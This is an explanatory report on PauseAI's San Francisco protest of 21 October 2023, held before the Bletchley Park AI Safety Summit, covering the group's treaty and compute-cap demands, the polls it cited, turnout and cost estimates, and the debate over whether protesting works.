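# The PauseAI protest in San Francisco on 21 October 2023

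## Who organised the protest day, and why before the Bletchley Park summit

On Saturday 21 October 2023, the campaign group PauseAI held protests in several cities. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, had started the group that spring to campaign for a worldwide pause in training AI systems more capable than existing ones. The pause would last until someone could show that such systems are safe. The protests took place eleven days before the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Holly Elmore organised the San Francisco protest, and one participant estimated that 30 to 40 people attended. Nearly all the evidence about the day comes from people who organised it or took part, and they disagree on how many cities held protests.

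### The open letter and the group that followed it

The call for a pause is slightly older than the group. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed it. No pause followed, as Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) pointed out six months later.

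PauseAI took its name from the letter, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). That article and PauseAI's *About Us* both say the group was founded in Utrecht in May 2023. Politico's report on a protest in Brussels, which a blog reposted as *May 24, 2023* (2023), puts the launch slightly earlier, a month before the protest. Meindertsma, then 31, had begun to worry about AI after hearing a talk by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He ran a software firm, Ontola.io, and had co-founded an online platform for democratic participation, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He put his job on hold to campaign. "I cry every other day," he told Meaker (2023) in *Safety First*, a profile for WIRED. The magazine's editors judged the warnings of groups like his "far-fetched, but not that far-fetched".

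The group was small. Politico counted five protesters outside a Microsoft office in Brussels on 23 May. PauseAI now describes that protest as its first public action, but its list of past protests has two earlier entries, one outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. The list has ten protests before the protest day, excluding two events marked "not officially PauseAI". Five of the ten were in London, and the rest were in places as far apart as New York and Melbourne. There is no reliable figure for the group's membership that autumn.

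On 30 May, a week after Brussels, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement. It declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not ask for a pause, and three of them ran companies that PauseAI wanted to stop. But PauseAI could now quote the industry's own leaders on the danger, as it did in October.

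### How Holly Elmore came to organise in San Francisco

Elmore had spent about a decade in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she also organised for the movement, and she had researched wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024, she said that she had followed the AI safety debate for ten years without working on it. The open letter and the polls that came out after it led her to start.

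By Elmore's account, people who worried about AI had long told each other that the public would not understand the issue and that politicians would think them mad, so anyone who raised it would lose their influence. That left technical research and friendly persuasion of the people building the systems. Then surveys found strong support for regulating AI. The figures PauseAI used that autumn were over 70% for slowing AI down and over 60% for rules that would prevent superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Elmore concluded from the surveys that public campaigning was the obvious next step, and she expected others to take it. When they showed less enthusiasm than she had hoped, she did it herself.

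In a funding proposal that July, Elmore (2023) wrote that people in AI safety were biased against political advocacy, and that people in her earlier field, animal advocacy, had made a similar mistake. She argued that quiet negotiations with companies over cage sizes had worked partly because louder groups were active outside the negotiations. On 29 September she led a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office, and around the time of the protest day she was setting up PauseAI US, a separate American organisation.

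### Why the organisers chose a date before the summit

PauseAI had been asking for a summit since the spring. In its press release for the Brussels protest, PauseAI (2023) argued that governments had to impose a pause because AI companies were racing each other and would not give up their position voluntarily. It also argued that each country had a reason not to pause first, because it would fall behind the others, so governments needed to meet and pause together. Five months later, the UK was about to bring governments together at Bletchley Park. Nothing suggests that PauseAI's request contributed to this, but the request explains why the group treated the summit as an opportunity rather than something to oppose.

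Others who wanted to slow AI down agreed. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute director who organised the open letter, told Axios in September that he was "pretty hopeful" about the British process. In *TOMORROW*, an announcement posted the day before the protests, Elmore (2023) called the summit "the perfect opportunity" for first steps towards international regulation.

The summit's agenda was more modest, and a limit on training was not among its five objectives. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an official introduction to the event, describes a meeting of around 100 participants about "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the time. It names two dangers: people misusing such models, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and people losing control of them. The objectives are a shared understanding of the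 risks, a process for international collaboration, "appropriate measures" that companies and other organisations should take, joint work on safety research, and a showcase of the good that AI can do.

Elmore recalled in the interview that, as the summit approached, the messages from London alternated between a firm focus on safety and reassurances to industry that nobody wanted to stop it. The protests were meant to hold the summit's organisers to the focus on safety. In a comment under the copy of *TOMORROW* on the forum LessWrong, she said the protest was aimed at the governments attending and their plans for regulation. A protest eleven days ahead could in principle still reach delegates before they travelled. PauseAI planned another for 1 November at Bletchley Park.

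The campaigners objected to remarks by Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, who had spent the autumn discussing it with other countries and with AI companies. In the press release for the protest day, PauseAI (2023) quoted him as saying that "Pausing AI development now would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" to come out of the meeting. It concluded that the UK did not plan to use the summit for strong regulation.

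Both quotations come from sources that disagreed with Clifford. PauseAI (2023) repeated them word for word on its page for the Bletchley Park protest, without the surrounding remarks. Clifford may have said this when he took questions from the public on X on 2 October, but that is a guess. The position itself is not in much doubt. Three days after the protest day, a government spokesman told the House of Lords that nobody yet understood AI well enough to regulate it "in a way that is not premature" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). That goes further than Clifford's position, since it covers regulation in general and not only a pause. Clifford's own role was narrow. He told MPs on 8 November, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that he was "just" the Prime Minister's representative for the summit and was about to return to the private sector.

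Much of this dispute was about how long the world had. Meindertsma said in the press release that he was glad of British leadership but felt it lacked urgency. In 2020, he noted, forecasters had expected human-level AI in 2055, and now the average prediction was 2026. On the Bletchley Park page, PauseAI complained that the government was relying on estimates from before ChatGPT and so believed it had many years to prepare. A summit that only began a process was too slow if Meindertsma's date was right, but someone who expected decades could reasonably call a pause premature. The London organisers were warmer towards the government. Alistair Stewart, a founder of the British group, told a local paper before the protest that ministers seemed to be taking the subject seriously compared with other administrations, and that the protesters' job was to say that this was not enough (Foot, 2023, *New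 Pause AI demand for moratorium*).

### How many cities took part

The list of cities kept changing. In September the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, advertised protests in seven countries but named no city for two of them. The organisers' post of 12 October also listed seven countries. A few days later *Open Thread 298*, a notice on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentioned protests in eight cities. The press release named eight countries with one city in each, and on 20 October Elmore announced seven locations in six countries.

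| Place | September notice | Press release | Elmore, 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | yes | yes | yes |
| London | yes | yes | yes |
| The Hague | yes | yes | yes |
| Melbourne | no | yes | yes |
| Ottawa | no | yes | yes |
| Copenhagen | no | yes | yes |
| Boston | no | no | yes |
| Jerusalem | yes | yes | no |
| Germany | yes, no city | yes, Berlin | no |
| Brussels | yes | no | no |
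| Italy | yes, no city | no | no |

The press release has no date, but it describes the summit as "in two weeks", which would make it a few days older than Elmore's announcement. Jerusalem and Berlin probably dropped out late and Boston joined, though PauseAI's event page showed both versions, with Boston in the list at the top and the other two in the press release below it. Elmore again spoke of seven protests around the world in the 2024 interview, which gives her figure some support. A group called Align the World, rather than PauseAI, organised the one in Ottawa.

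Apart from that later remark, all of these lists are announcements, so they don't show that the protests took place. San Francisco is the only city for which people who were there left an account, in the LessWrong comments. For London, Foot's article gives a time and place (2pm, Parliament Square Gardens), but it appeared the day before. A later newsletter from the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) says that people protested "around the world" but names no city, and PauseAI's list of past protests has only "International protest" for that date. The other six probably went ahead in some form, but how many people attended them is unknown.

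That makes it hard to check whether this was, as PauseAI expected, the largest protest yet for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin". It may well have been, since the earlier ones had been tiny. PauseAI UK says the largest protest purely about the risks of AI was a march in London in February 2026, with around 300 people.

### The organisers' own doubts

The post of 12 October, which promoted the protests to effective altruists, is full of doubt, while the press release expresses none. *The International PauseAI Protest*, subtitled "Activism under uncertainty", lists seven "crucial considerations" about whether a pause would be good and six about whether protesting for one would be, with a "meta" question at the end of each list. Only one gets a confident answer. The writer says the risk from AI is clearly not acceptable if things carry on as they are, and then asks whether a pause would actually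 reduce it.

A pause in training larger models could lead to a sudden leap in capabilities afterwards, because of what people in the field call hardware overhang. Chip makers would go on improving their chips during the pause, so developers would come out of it with far more computing power than their last models used. The writer asks whether such a leap would be much more dangerous than gradual progress, and whether governments could pause hardware as well.

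A pause raises a similar problem for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. If that research mostly needs time, a pause provides it, and the benefit might outweigh some overhang. But if researchers can only make progress by studying more advanced systems, they could spend the pause waiting, and the leap in capabilities that follows could then cut short the most useful period for their research.

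The writer treats whether to protest and whether to pause as separate questions because the answers can differ. Calling for a pause could push companies to try harder on safety even if a pause would be a mistake, and campaigning for one could turn companies against anyone who talks about extinction even if a pause would be right. The writer also asks whether protests would make AI a partisan issue or use up goodwill that other safety advocates needed inside labs and governments. Protests might instead help those advocates, the writer says, by giving politicians public support for rules that had seemed too radical. Readers still had to choose, since they would "either attend the protest or not".

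One commenter downvoted the LessWrong announcement, arguing that protest works as well for bad causes as for good ones, and that it ties a movement to positions it may later need to drop, for example if speeding AI up turned out to be better. The same commenter thought awareness was no longer a problem, as practically everyone had heard of the risk. Another disagreed, saying that in their experience, well-educated people outside the technology world knew of extinction by AI only from fiction. Such people hear academics describe a catastrophe, see nobody angry about it, and reasonably infer that the academics do not believe it either.

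## What the protesters demanded

PauseAI published three requests for the protest day. It asked policymakers not to let companies build a superintelligence, and to apply rules and hardware restrictions before training starts because, it argued, it is very hard to control who gets hold of a new capability once a company has achieved it. It asked companies to say openly that they support a pause in principle, but did not ask any of them to stop alone because it accepted that they were "locked in a race". It asked delegates to the summit to put safety before economic growth and be "the adult in the room".

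None of the three requests mentions a treaty, and a single government could have carried out the ban on its own. But when advertising the event, the organisers repeated that countries could not realistically act alone, and they called on delegates to argue for a pause at the summit. The press release urged policymakers and delegates to work towards a ban on superintelligent AI. The web page also linked to PauseAI's full proposal, which has a treaty as its main aim, so a pause treaty was the group's policy on the day.

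For the protest at Bletchley Park on 1 November, PauseAI kept the same requests and added a call for "an immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI research and development.

### What the treaty would prohibit, and who would enforce it

Meindertsma had described the treaty earlier in 2023 in an essay with Otto Barten. Barten runs the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about extinction risks. They wanted governments to prohibit the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so regulators would limit compute, the amount of computation used in training. They would adjust the limit over time, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. The US and the UK, home to the leading labs, could start with national laws at very short notice. An international agreement would have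 to follow, and Barten and Meindertsma called the autumn summit "a fitting moment to sign a treaty". They warned against leaving China out.

The full proposal (PauseAI, 2024) calls for a treaty signed by all UN member states. The treaty would set up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and developers would need the agency's approval for training runs above a certain size. The example threshold is one billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. This version of the proposal describes the Bletchley Park summit as a past event, so the group had edited the text since the protest and may have changed the figures too.

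Training a general-purpose model above a much higher limit would be prohibited unless its safety could be guaranteed. A model would be over the limit if it had more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) to train, or was likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Inspectors would look for forbidden training runs by tracking chips, visiting data centres and chip factories, and monitoring energy use. Independent testers would check finished models for dangerous capabilities, and the agency would then have to approve the models before release. Narrow systems, such as those that recognise cancer in images, would be exempt.

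PauseAI thinks inspectors could enforce this because training at this scale takes so many chips. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in real training, so 10,000 of them need about a month to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Few organisations own that many chips, and a data centre full of them is hard to hide.

Enforcement gets harder as chips and algorithms improve. According to the proposal, someone will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. For that stage, it suggests limits on publishing training algorithms and on improving chips, which would affect far more people than a cap on a handful of companies.

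The threshold for approval is also hard to reconcile with how Meindertsma presented the demand. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), he told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that the pause was only for the largest models. The approval threshold of one billion parameters is a thousandth of the size at which the prohibition starts, and OpenAI's GPT-2 already exceeded one billion in 2019.

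Like PauseAI, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a limit on compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* contains their draft treaty, which has such a limit as its main provision.

### How long a pause would last

Elmore told The Inside View that she wanted "an indefinite global pause" on developing AI more advanced than what already existed, ideally through a UN treaty like the one on nuclear non-proliferation. She said she would stop campaigning if researchers solved safety. She thought people might decide not to build the technology at all if researchers had made no progress after fifty years.

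Meindertsma wanted the pause to last until AI could be "provably safe", meaning that developers had a mathematical guarantee against very dangerous behaviour. Greenberg asked how that could work for a system that finds security flaws in software, since both attackers and defenders could use it. Meindertsma said he did not know how to build a provably safe system, or even exactly how to define one. He conceded that his proposal was "a bit vague", but argued that governments can reverse a pause, while nobody can reverse the arrival of superhuman AI. That is a fair argument for caution, though it means that a pause could be permanent. PauseAI accepts this and proposes that nobody should ever train such systems if the alignment problem has no solution.

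Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate in which everyone thought AI was dangerous, but the participants could not agree on what a pause was or whether it would help. Some preferred a "surgical pause", which would start once researchers had learned as much as they safely could from stronger systems. Elmore thought this was crazy because nobody knows when that point will come. She compared it to planning to brake just before a cliff without knowing where the edge is.

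### Where the polls and risk estimates came from

The organisers cited polls without saying who had answered them. Their figure of over 70% support for slowing AI down probably comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters online for the poll in July 2023. Of these, 72% preferred slowing the development of AI and 8% preferred speeding it up. The institute was founded partly to advocate for regulation, so it is not a neutral pollster.

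The source of the other figure, over 60% for preventing superintelligence, is less clear. It is probably the institute's September survey of 1,118 American voters. Press reports gave a result of 63%, but this is not in the announcement, the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. A Sentience Institute survey would also fit both claims. According to PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, 71% of the survey's American respondents supported regulation to slow development and 62.9% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reported that 60% of British voters supported preventing superintelligence, but it came out four days after the protest.

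The answers depended heavily on the options. An overview of American polls by the research group AI Impacts includes one by Public First that offered a middle option: 33% wanted to slow down, 39% wanted to continue at the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% said development was too fast and 30% said the pace was fine. Measures closer to PauseAI's actual demand had more supporters than opponents, but their support also fell short of the 70% in the headline figures. PauseAI's own list includes a poll in which 50% of Americans supported a pause and 25% opposed one, and another in which 49% supported an international treaty banning smarter-than-human AI and 20% opposed it.

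The risk estimates are weaker evidence. The organisers called human extinction "likely" because average estimates ranged from 14% to 40%, but even 40% is less than an even chance. The 14% matches the mean answer in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, where the median was only 5%, so a minority of high estimates pulled the average up. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, published by If Anyone Builds It, reports that the survey asked 738 people from two academic AI conferences about an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a later survey in the series and argued that its questions promoted the idea of an existential threat.

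The 40% appears to be the mean estimate from a 2021 survey of 44 AI safety researchers, which PauseAI cites in its *List of p(doom) values*. They estimated the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems had not done what their operators intended. Extinction would count, and so would a future in which people survived but achieved only a small part of what they could have. The median estimate was 30%.

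The discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results* raises doubts about the sample. The person who ran the survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, and so did five of the 27 respondents who named an employer. The MIRI group's mean estimate was 80%, and excluding both that group and those who named no employer lowers the overall mean to about 28%. Another survey, with 75 respondents, had a mean of 23% and a median of 10%, although it covered more ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. These surveys do support the more modest claim that many researchers saw a substantial risk of disaster, and the case for a pause depends on little more than that.

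### Objections to the demand

A commenter on Elmore's LessWrong announcement asked why the protest opposed training bigger models rather than making better chips. The commenter thought a strong hardware pause would be more reliable, with H100 production stopped and, ideally, governments buying back the chips already sold. The commenter admitted that this would do more economic damage and that the danger of frontier models was easier to explain. Elmore replied that rules on compute were the most immediate way for governments to deal with the creation of frontier models. She said enforcing them would require at least tracking hardware, and that she wanted to campaign on chip development later.

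Another commenter, by contrast, worried that the demand would sound too weak. The commenter called stopping only models "stronger than gpt4" "a ridiculously lightweight ask" and said activists in other movements would want to know why GPT-4 itself should be kept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had made a similar criticism in TIME of the March 2023 open letter, which also set its limit at GPT-4. He wrote that a six-month moratorium was better than none, but that the letter asked for too little because nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds are.

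PauseAI's demand had no six-month limit, which partly answers this objection. Elmore's case for a low limit on training answers some of the rest. She argued that if training stops well short of the danger, someone who breaks the pause with a stockpile of chips will not immediately produce something catastrophic. She also thought a simple, uncompromising demand made weaker measures easier to win, and she would have been happy with a compromise that only slowed development.

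The organisers had themselves raised the danger that hardware would build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. Elmore disputed the assumption that chip makers would carry on as before. She argued that data centres were by far the biggest users of advanced chips, so a cap on training would remove much of the demand that funded better hardware. Other uses could not make up the difference, she suggested, because there are "only so many Pixar movies". But existing models would stay legal, and companies would still need chips to run them for customers, so demand might fall less than she expected.

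She was more worried that algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so that a dangerous model would need less compute each year. She called this the most serious technical objection and proposed monitoring algorithms as well, though she admitted that this is harder. A response in the discussion of *Is pausing AI possible* goes further. It estimates that a strictly enforced compute limit would slow AI by a factor of two to four, and expresses doubt that even the best policies would delay superhuman AI by more than a couple of years. On that view, it is misleading to call a compute limit a pause, because it would only slow AI down.

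### What the summit produced, and the demand since then

The summit did not produce a treaty or a limit on training. On its first day, the attending countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes as a shared recognition of AI's opportunities and risks and of the need to work together on frontier AI safety. The European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, joined it, according to Cooley's *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). Meyer's *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start* (2023) was fairly positive, but a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the text as "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes".

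Meindertsma's group took a position between the two. PauseAI's unsigned page *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* calls the declaration "an important first step, yet it is far from enough" and repeats the demand for a binding treaty. Elmore said the best outcome would have been an agreement to cap models at the level of GPT-4.

PauseAI protested again before the Seoul summit in May 2024, this time in 13 countries, according to TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024). By February 2025 it had lost patience with summits. PauseAI (2025) says that they had produced nothing legally binding, and asks for a faster way of making treaties that no single country could veto. The revised proposal also sets its limit at a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, instead of by comparison with GPT-4. GPT-4 scored about 86%, so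 the limit hardly changed. PauseAI (2026) adds that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system even if it was safe, for instance because they objected to the values built into it.

By 2026 there were more detailed versions of the idea than PauseAI's, but still no treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose limiting training compute, tracking chips and banning dangerous research. In MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, the US and China initially form a council that decides unanimously, so either could block a decision. Scher et al. judge that the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but say that the political will does not exist.

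The public is worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Both measures are milder than a ban on training. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. PauseAI blames the lack of a pause on politicians' incentives. It says politicians hear good arguments about the risk but have no organised voters who care about it. One member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support.

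## What happened in San Francisco, and what it cost

Elmore told The Inside View that the San Francisco protest was in a park and that the protesters wore orange shirts. She did not name the park, and neither did the participants who wrote about the day on LessWrong. Her announcement gave only a Facebook link for San Francisco.

The protest probably started at 4pm. The evidence is *Berkeley, California, USA* (2023), a notice for a meetup of Astral Codex Ten readers, held across the bay at 3pm that day. The meetup's organiser offered to lead a group to the protest, leaving between 3:15 and 3:30, and to bring them back before the meetup ended. Someone pointed out that the protest was "now listed at 4", which suggests the time had changed, and the organiser replied that the group would leave early enough to arrive on time. The protest lasted two hours, so it probably ended at about 6pm. The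 number of people who came from Berkeley is unknown.

One person who planned to go had promised T-shirts, costumes and signs, with food and drinks afterwards. Protesters handed out leaflets. A two-minute edited video and a first batch of photographs appeared on LessWrong after the event.

### Who came, and who noticed

The fullest account is a LessWrong comment by a participant, who had "a decent time" and estimated the turnout at 30 to 40. The participant already knew about 80% of the protesters in person from the Bay Area's effective altruist, AI alignment and rationalist circles. (The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, who try to reason more accurately.) Some of the other six to eight people may have belonged to the same circles. The participant concluded that PauseAI had not yet started an independent protest movement.

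Passers-by seemed fairly sympathetic. About one group in four took a leaflet, though the participant put a question mark after that figure, and an occasional driver honked in support. The participant guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people walked or drove past and noticed the protest. That is 17 to 25 people a minute for two hours, which is plausible next to a busy road but not in a quiet corner of a park. These are all one person's impressions, and nobody seems to have published a second count. The participant was not promoting the event, though, and said it was unclear whether the protest had done anything.

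Before the protests, someone helping with logistics in San Francisco wrote that "hundreds of people" would come out in eight countries. The San Francisco turnout fits that prediction only if the other cities drew about as many people. Seven protests of 30 to 40 people would total 210 to 280.

The Bay Area had many more potential protesters than the 2023 protest drew. Nearly 200 people marched there in March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an organiser describes a later San Francisco crowd as mostly people who thought AI was quite likely to kill everyone, and who had mostly stayed away from earlier protests, including PauseAI's. Nearly everyone in that crowd came because of a personal connection. So it isn't surprising that the 2023 protesters mostly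 knew each other, but they were a small part of their community.

### Two ways of counting the cost

The day after the protest, Elmore wrote that it and the Meta protest had each cost around $2,000, not counting her salary. She said that at that price she would "call them pretty successful already". The participant who had estimated the turnout objected that most of the cost was the protesters' time, which for many of them was worth $100 an hour or more, and put the realistic figure above $10,000.

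At $100 an hour, two hours each for 35 people comes to $7,000. Elmore's expenses bring the total to $9,000, a little less than the participant's figure. Including an hour of travel per person would raise the total to $12,500.

Neither figure includes Elmore's pay. In her funding request on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support, she had asked for $50,000 to cover six months' salary and self-employment tax, and $10,000 for events, transport, fees and supplies. The Meta protest took place about three weeks before this one. If she spent all that time preparing for the protest day, her salary at that rate would add almost $5,800.

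| What the total includes | Total | Per passer-by, if 3,000 noticed | Per passer-by, if 2,000 noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses only | $2,000 | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Expenses, and attendees' time at $50 an hour | $5,500 | $1.83 | $2.75 |
| Expenses, and attendees' time at $100 an hour | $9,000 | $3.00 | $4.50 |
| Expenses, attendees' time at $100 an hour, and three weeks of Elmore's salary | $14,800 | $4.93 | $7.40 |

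The $50 rate comes from another attendee, who argued that people who work at weekends get less done then than in their first 40 hours of the week, so their weekend time should count for about half as much. Other commenters doubted that the protesters had lost any money. One asked whether they would otherwise have spent that Saturday afternoon earning $100 an hour. Another pointed out that most of them were not contractors, and that an extra hour of weekend work has little effect on anyone's chance of a raise.

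The participant replied that the calculation applied "at least" to them. They had found protesting more exhausting than ordinary work, and thought they had probably lost more than an hour of work for each hour of protest. They accepted that the rate was debatable, but said that most attendees had done less of something else and that the estimate had to include this somehow.

Some people would otherwise have spent the time on leisure. The attendee who suggested halving the rate called the protest "kind of a fun adventure" and would have paid "quite a bit of money" to go. They felt stronger for having said in public what they believed about something that worried them. For someone like that, the two hours were a benefit and should not be in the total. Effective altruists had disagreed about this in an older exchange about protests. One side wanted proof that protesting was a better use of time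 than earning money to donate, studying or resting. The other replied that people budget their time in categories, so a protest usually replaces another leisure activity rather than paid work.

Elmore answered that she had only called the protests "financially cheap". She agreed that they took attendees' time and effort, and argued that this effort was what made a demonstration effective. In her announcement, she had already told readers that money could not replace turning up in person. She has a point, because onlookers would learn little about how much people cared from a crowd that had given up nothing. But this also means that the attendees made a real sacrifice, even if it was worth making. Elmore thought she was probably the only person the protest had seriously kept from doing something else.

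The $2,000 figure is the right one for a donor deciding whether to fund another protest. The higher figures are closer to the real cost for people in AI safety deciding how to spend a Saturday, particularly those who would otherwise have worked on the same problem. None of the figures measures the cost of changing someone's mind, since noticing a protest from a car is very different from being persuaded by it. They also leave out people who saw the protest online. The person who posted the video said most people hear the message that way, well after the event, but gave no view counts.

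### The argument over whether to protest at all

Some LessWrong readers objected to protests on principle. The commenter who had downvoted Elmore's announcement called them "a symmetric weapon" because they serve bad causes as well as good ones. A careful argument is supposed to be asymmetric, because it should be easier to make for something true. The commenter also thought that protests encourage people to think as a group against an enemy. The commenter wrote that LessWrong stands for deep conversation between individuals, while people mostly go to protests for companionship and to let out their feelings.

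The commenter also argued that because a poster has room for only a few words, protesters have to simplify their message and hide their disagreements, so anyone they persuade has changed their mind for a bad reason. The commenter thought most people with a background in AI safety would do more good by reading papers, running experiments or talking to those around them. In the commenter's view, protesting showed that "you do not have anything more to offer than your presence" and was a good choice only in rare cases, mostly as a last resort.

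Others also disliked slogans. In a dialogue with Elmore on LessWrong shortly before the protest day, one speaker admitted to instinctively feeling that "advocacy is dumb", because activists always seemed to be holding signs too simple to be true. A reader recognised the feeling but called it an aversion rather than an argument. Another pointed out that people do not expect a sign to contain every qualification. A more practical worry was that too crude a message would put off machine learning engineers and lead the public to demand measures that looked tough but did little.

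The strongest reply was that people doubt a danger nobody is angry about, so they treat extinction from AI as an academic problem that won't affect them. On this view, the protest's main message was that some people who knew the subject were worried enough to stand in a park with signs, which a slogan could convey. Another commenter noted that, according to some polls, most people already supported slowing AI down, so a protest could show them how many others agreed.

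This reply doesn't meet every objection, because people can use visible alarm to persuade others whether they are right or wrong. But it weakens the claim that experts were wasting their time, since the public learns more from their presence than from a stranger's. About 80% of the San Francisco crowd came from circles that took the risk seriously, so the protest was well suited to conveying their alarm but was a poor way to show broad public support.

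Elmore told The Inside View that some people thought a small protest was worse than none, because low turnout makes a cause look weak and finishes it off. She disagreed, saying that all her organising had started small and grown. A LessWrong commenter doubted that big protests grow out of years of small ones, and thought that heavy media coverage and online discussion usually came first. Someone replied that even the Women's March, which seemed to come together suddenly in 2017, relied on groups with a long history of smaller demonstrations.

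### What research says about protests

In 2025, a writer in the effective altruism movement reviewed the research on whether protests work. The writer disclosed donating to PauseAI US in 2024 and admitted hoping that protests do work.

Most of the research is hard to interpret because people protest where their cause is already popular. A county that has a large protest and then votes the protesters' way might have voted that way without it. The reviewer therefore considered only natural experiments, in which something close to chance, usually the weather, affected where people protested. Fewer people protest in the rain, so researchers can compare counties that had unexpected rain on the day of a protest with counties that stayed dry.

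There were five such studies, all American. One found that the Republican share of a later vote was about 1.6 percentage points lower where it had rained on the Tea Party protests of April 2009. The researchers checked this by showing that rain on the protest day did not predict the results of the 2008 election, which had already happened, and that rain on 627 other dates almost never had as large an apparent effect. Another study found that rain on the first Earth Day, in 1970, predicted weaker support for environmental spending and more birth defects years later.

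The other three studies were less useful. A study of the Black Lives Matter protests failed its own check because rain also seemed to affect the vote in six of nine periods without the protests. The reviewer left it out of the combined estimates. Rain did not predict attendance at the Women's March, so the researchers used a more complicated measure of the weather. The study of the civil rights era used rain only to examine violent protests and found that they backfired.

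The reviewer combined the Tea Party, Women's March and Earth Day results and found an average gain of 1.6 percentage points in vote share, with a standard error of 0.5. For Earth Day, the reviewer used a survey measure in place of votes. The reviewer was 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts, but only about 75% confident in the combined result. To test how unpublished failed studies might affect that result, the reviewer added an imaginary study with no effect for each real one. This halved the gain to 0.8 points and left it only just statistically significant.

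These findings are hard to apply to 35 people in a park. The Tea Party study implies about 12.6 extra votes for each protester and the Women's March study about three, so the San Francisco protest would have produced between 105 and 440 votes. But there was no vote on pausing AI. The reviewer also warned that all the protests in the studies were large and nationwide, with aims not far outside ordinary politics, and did not know whether the results would hold for small or local ones.

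The laboratory experiments that the reviewer set aside may be closer to the San Francisco case. In them, people who read news articles about nonviolent protests became more likely to say they supported the cause. A small protest could have the same effect if someone wrote an article about it. But *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, which draws on the campaigns against genetically modified crops, concludes that a pause would be hard to win in the short run because the protests had no political allies.

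Elmore wrote that she would not have taken the review to heart if it had found no effect, and that a few historical cases should only adjust her view of how protests work. She compared protests to persuasive writing, which everyone has seen change someone's mind although the evidence that it achieves its aims might be thin. She organised protests because visible alarm had been missing from the debate about AI safety, and because it is so hard to get people to turn up that attending shows real commitment. Another reader suggested that the first protests on an issue might matter more than later ones, which would favour the 2023 protests, but none of the five studies tested this.

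## Why the press took less interest than in the Meta protest

There seems to be no news report online about the San Francisco protest, though newspaper archives may hold one. Elmore told The Inside View in early 2024, "We didn't get as much media attention as we thought we would."

The day after the October protest, it was too early to judge press interest. Elmore wrote then that most of the coverage of the Meta protest had appeared in the two weeks after it. For the October protest, that period ran until 4 November and included the summit, a far bigger event for reporters who covered AI. The summit could have drawn attention away from the protesters or given reporters a reason to mention them.

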